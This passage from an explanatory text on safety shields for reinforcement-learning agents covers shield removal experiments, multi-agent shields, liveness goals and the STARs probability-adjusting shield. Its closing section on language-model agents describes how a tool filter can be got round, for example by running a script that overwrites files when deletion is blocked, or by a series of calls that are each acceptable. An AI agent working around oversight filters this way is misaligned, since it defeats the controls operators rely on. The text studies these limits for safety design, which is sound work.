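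The shield needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. If it only has to avoid forbidden states, a conservative model like the tank's, which includes every real transition, is enough. (One sentence in the paper reverses this condition, but the formal definition is correct.) If the shield also has to keep a goal reachable, the list of transitions must be exact, because a transition that can't actually happen could look like a way out of a dead end.

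The number of possible lists grows much faster than the number of states. Ten states can form 1,023 lists, and twenty can form more than a million. Carr and colleagues use a solver for logical formulas to avoid going through them all. They computed the shield for each of their six test tasks within a few minutes, though the tasks were small grid worlds. One task, avoiding a faster robot, had 4,232 states.

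They trained agents with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, for 5,000 episodes on each task. They kept the shield on in some runs and turned it off after the first 1,000 episodes in others, either suddenly or by gradually lowering the probability that it would act. The table gives the average number of violations over the six tasks. These figures must be totals, although the paper labels them as violations per episode, because an episode can have at most one violation.

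| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, about 63 percent of training episodes ended in a violation. When the shield was switched off suddenly, the agents had to learn from experience which actions it had been blocking. When it was phased out gradually, they occasionally took an action it would have blocked and received the penalty, while the shield still prevented most mistakes. The rewards of these gradually weaned agents stayed close to those of agents whose shield remained on.

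This is encouraging evidence that an agent can learn from its shield, but Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues found the opposite in *Snake*. In most of their experiments with deep Q-learning, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one. This happened even when the shield penalized the agent for every blocked action. The tasks and algorithms differ too much to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

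Even the gradual method caused 27 violations in training and 5 afterwards. Carr and colleagues suggest switching off a shield when it is too conservative and some of the states it blocks are unfortunate but not dangerous. They add that the trained policy can be easier to verify without the shield, since the analysis no longer has to include it. Neither reason justifies switching off the shield if one violation could injure someone.

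In tests, giving agents the list of possible states without a shield often sped up learning, but they still broke the rules because knowing where they might be wasn't enough to predict what would happen next.

### Several agents

Each additional agent multiplies the number of states in the model, as an extra variable does. One drone on a map of 36 cells has 36 possible positions. Two drones have 1,296 combined positions, and five have more than 60 million. If each can fly in four directions, the five drones also have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of moves at every step.

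The six-hour table for the game similar to *Snake* covered the risks from only one opponent, and the results for all four opponents were combined during the game. This keeps the table small, but it can miss danger that comes from two opponents at once. For example, a drone might be in a narrow street with another drone approaching from each end. A separate check of each opponent finds the position safe because the drone could fly away from either one, but together they block both ways out.

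Shields that treat every other agent as an enemy can also leave agents stuck. If two delivery drones meet at a narrow gap and each shield must prevent a collision whatever the other drone does, both may wait forever. A single central shield could let one through and hold the other back, but it needs reliable communication with both. Separate shields can do the same with a fixed rule, such as giving way to the drone from the left, but the guarantee then depends on every drone following that rule.

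Könighofer and colleagues explain that when agents have to act on separate information, most verification problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Researchers have built both central and distributed shields for particular systems, but a team can't assume that a shield for one robot will extend to a fleet.

### Goals that have to happen eventually

A drone that never takes off satisfies every rule against crashing. If it must deliver a package, the specification also needs a goal such as "eventually reach the destination." This is a liveness property, and an ordinary shield can't enforce it by watching for a violation. However long the drone has hovered, it might still reach the destination later, so no finite flight proves a violation.

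Adding a deadline turns the goal into an ordinary safety property. If the drone must arrive within 30 minutes, a flight of 31 minutes is a violation, and the shield can block any action that would make the deadline impossible to meet. But the model must then track time. At one step per second, a map of 36 cells becomes 36 × 1,800 = 64,800 combinations of position and time.

When a task has no deadline, a shield can at least keep the goal reachable, for example by stopping the drone from using up the battery it needs to get there. Carr and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield reaches its goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every allowed action in every situation it keeps returning to. An agent that explores at random meets this condition, but a trained policy that always makes the same choice may not, and it could circle safely forever without reaching the goal.

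The proof also doesn't limit how long the agent takes. In the task with the faster robot, an agent choosing at random from the allowed actions reached the exit before the episode ended only 8 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent without the shield. Even with the shield, a learner would rarely get the reward.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, describe a shield that pushes a finished policy towards such goals. It works on policies that choose their actions at random with certain probabilities, and it changes those probabilities as the run goes on:

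- It sets the probability of any unsafe action to zero.
- If an action is acceptable only a limited number of times, it lowers the probability with each use.
- If the system keeps passing up an action that it needs for its goal, it raises the probability with each missed opportunity.

Suppose a factory robot keeps returning to a junction. Its policy turns towards its work with probability 0.9 and towards the charger with probability 0.1. The shield adds γ to the charger's weight for every visit since the robot last turned that way, and rescales the two weights to add up to 1. With γ = 0.1, the probability of going to charge rises to (0.1 + 0.4)/(1 + 0.4), or 36 percent, after four missed visits, and to 70 percent after 20. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a set threshold. If that threshold is 5 percent, the robot is certain to go to the charger after 170 missed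 visits with γ = 0.1, or after 17 with γ = 1.

Operators can change γ while the robot is working. A low value leaves the policy mostly alone, and raising it makes the shield push harder toward the goal. Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy meets its goals if it starts from a state where this is possible, and that, under certain conditions, a small enough γ keeps the loss of reward as small as the designer wants. The shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or how the policy works internally. It can also handle new goals or a failed actuator without retraining the policy.

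The two guarantees trade off against each other, since a γ low enough to preserve almost all the reward can also make the wait very long. A robot with a limited battery has to reach the charger before the battery runs out, not just eventually, and an ordinary safety shield can enforce that deadline.

### Agents that act through language

A language-model agent acts by writing text and calling software tools, such as a file system or an email account. Engineers can put a rule-based filter between the agent and its tools. The filter can reliably detect a named operation but can seldom predict its consequences. If a rule blocks the command for deleting files, the agent may still run a script that overwrites them. A rule that allows email only to colleagues can't detect a false figure in a message.

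The tank's shield could be computed by backward search because its model listed every level that could follow from each valve setting. Nobody can write such a list for every possible message or program, so a backward search can't be run for these agents. Their filters usually check one call at a time, and so can miss the harm done by a series of calls that are each acceptable.

Some narrow parts of the problem do have a small model. If an agent may spend up to £500 a day, the filter only has to track the amount already spent that day and block any payment that would take the total above £500. As long as every payment goes through the filter, the agent can't get around the limit by splitting a large purchase into smaller ones. A person can check this rule as easily as the tank's table, though it won't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing within the limit.
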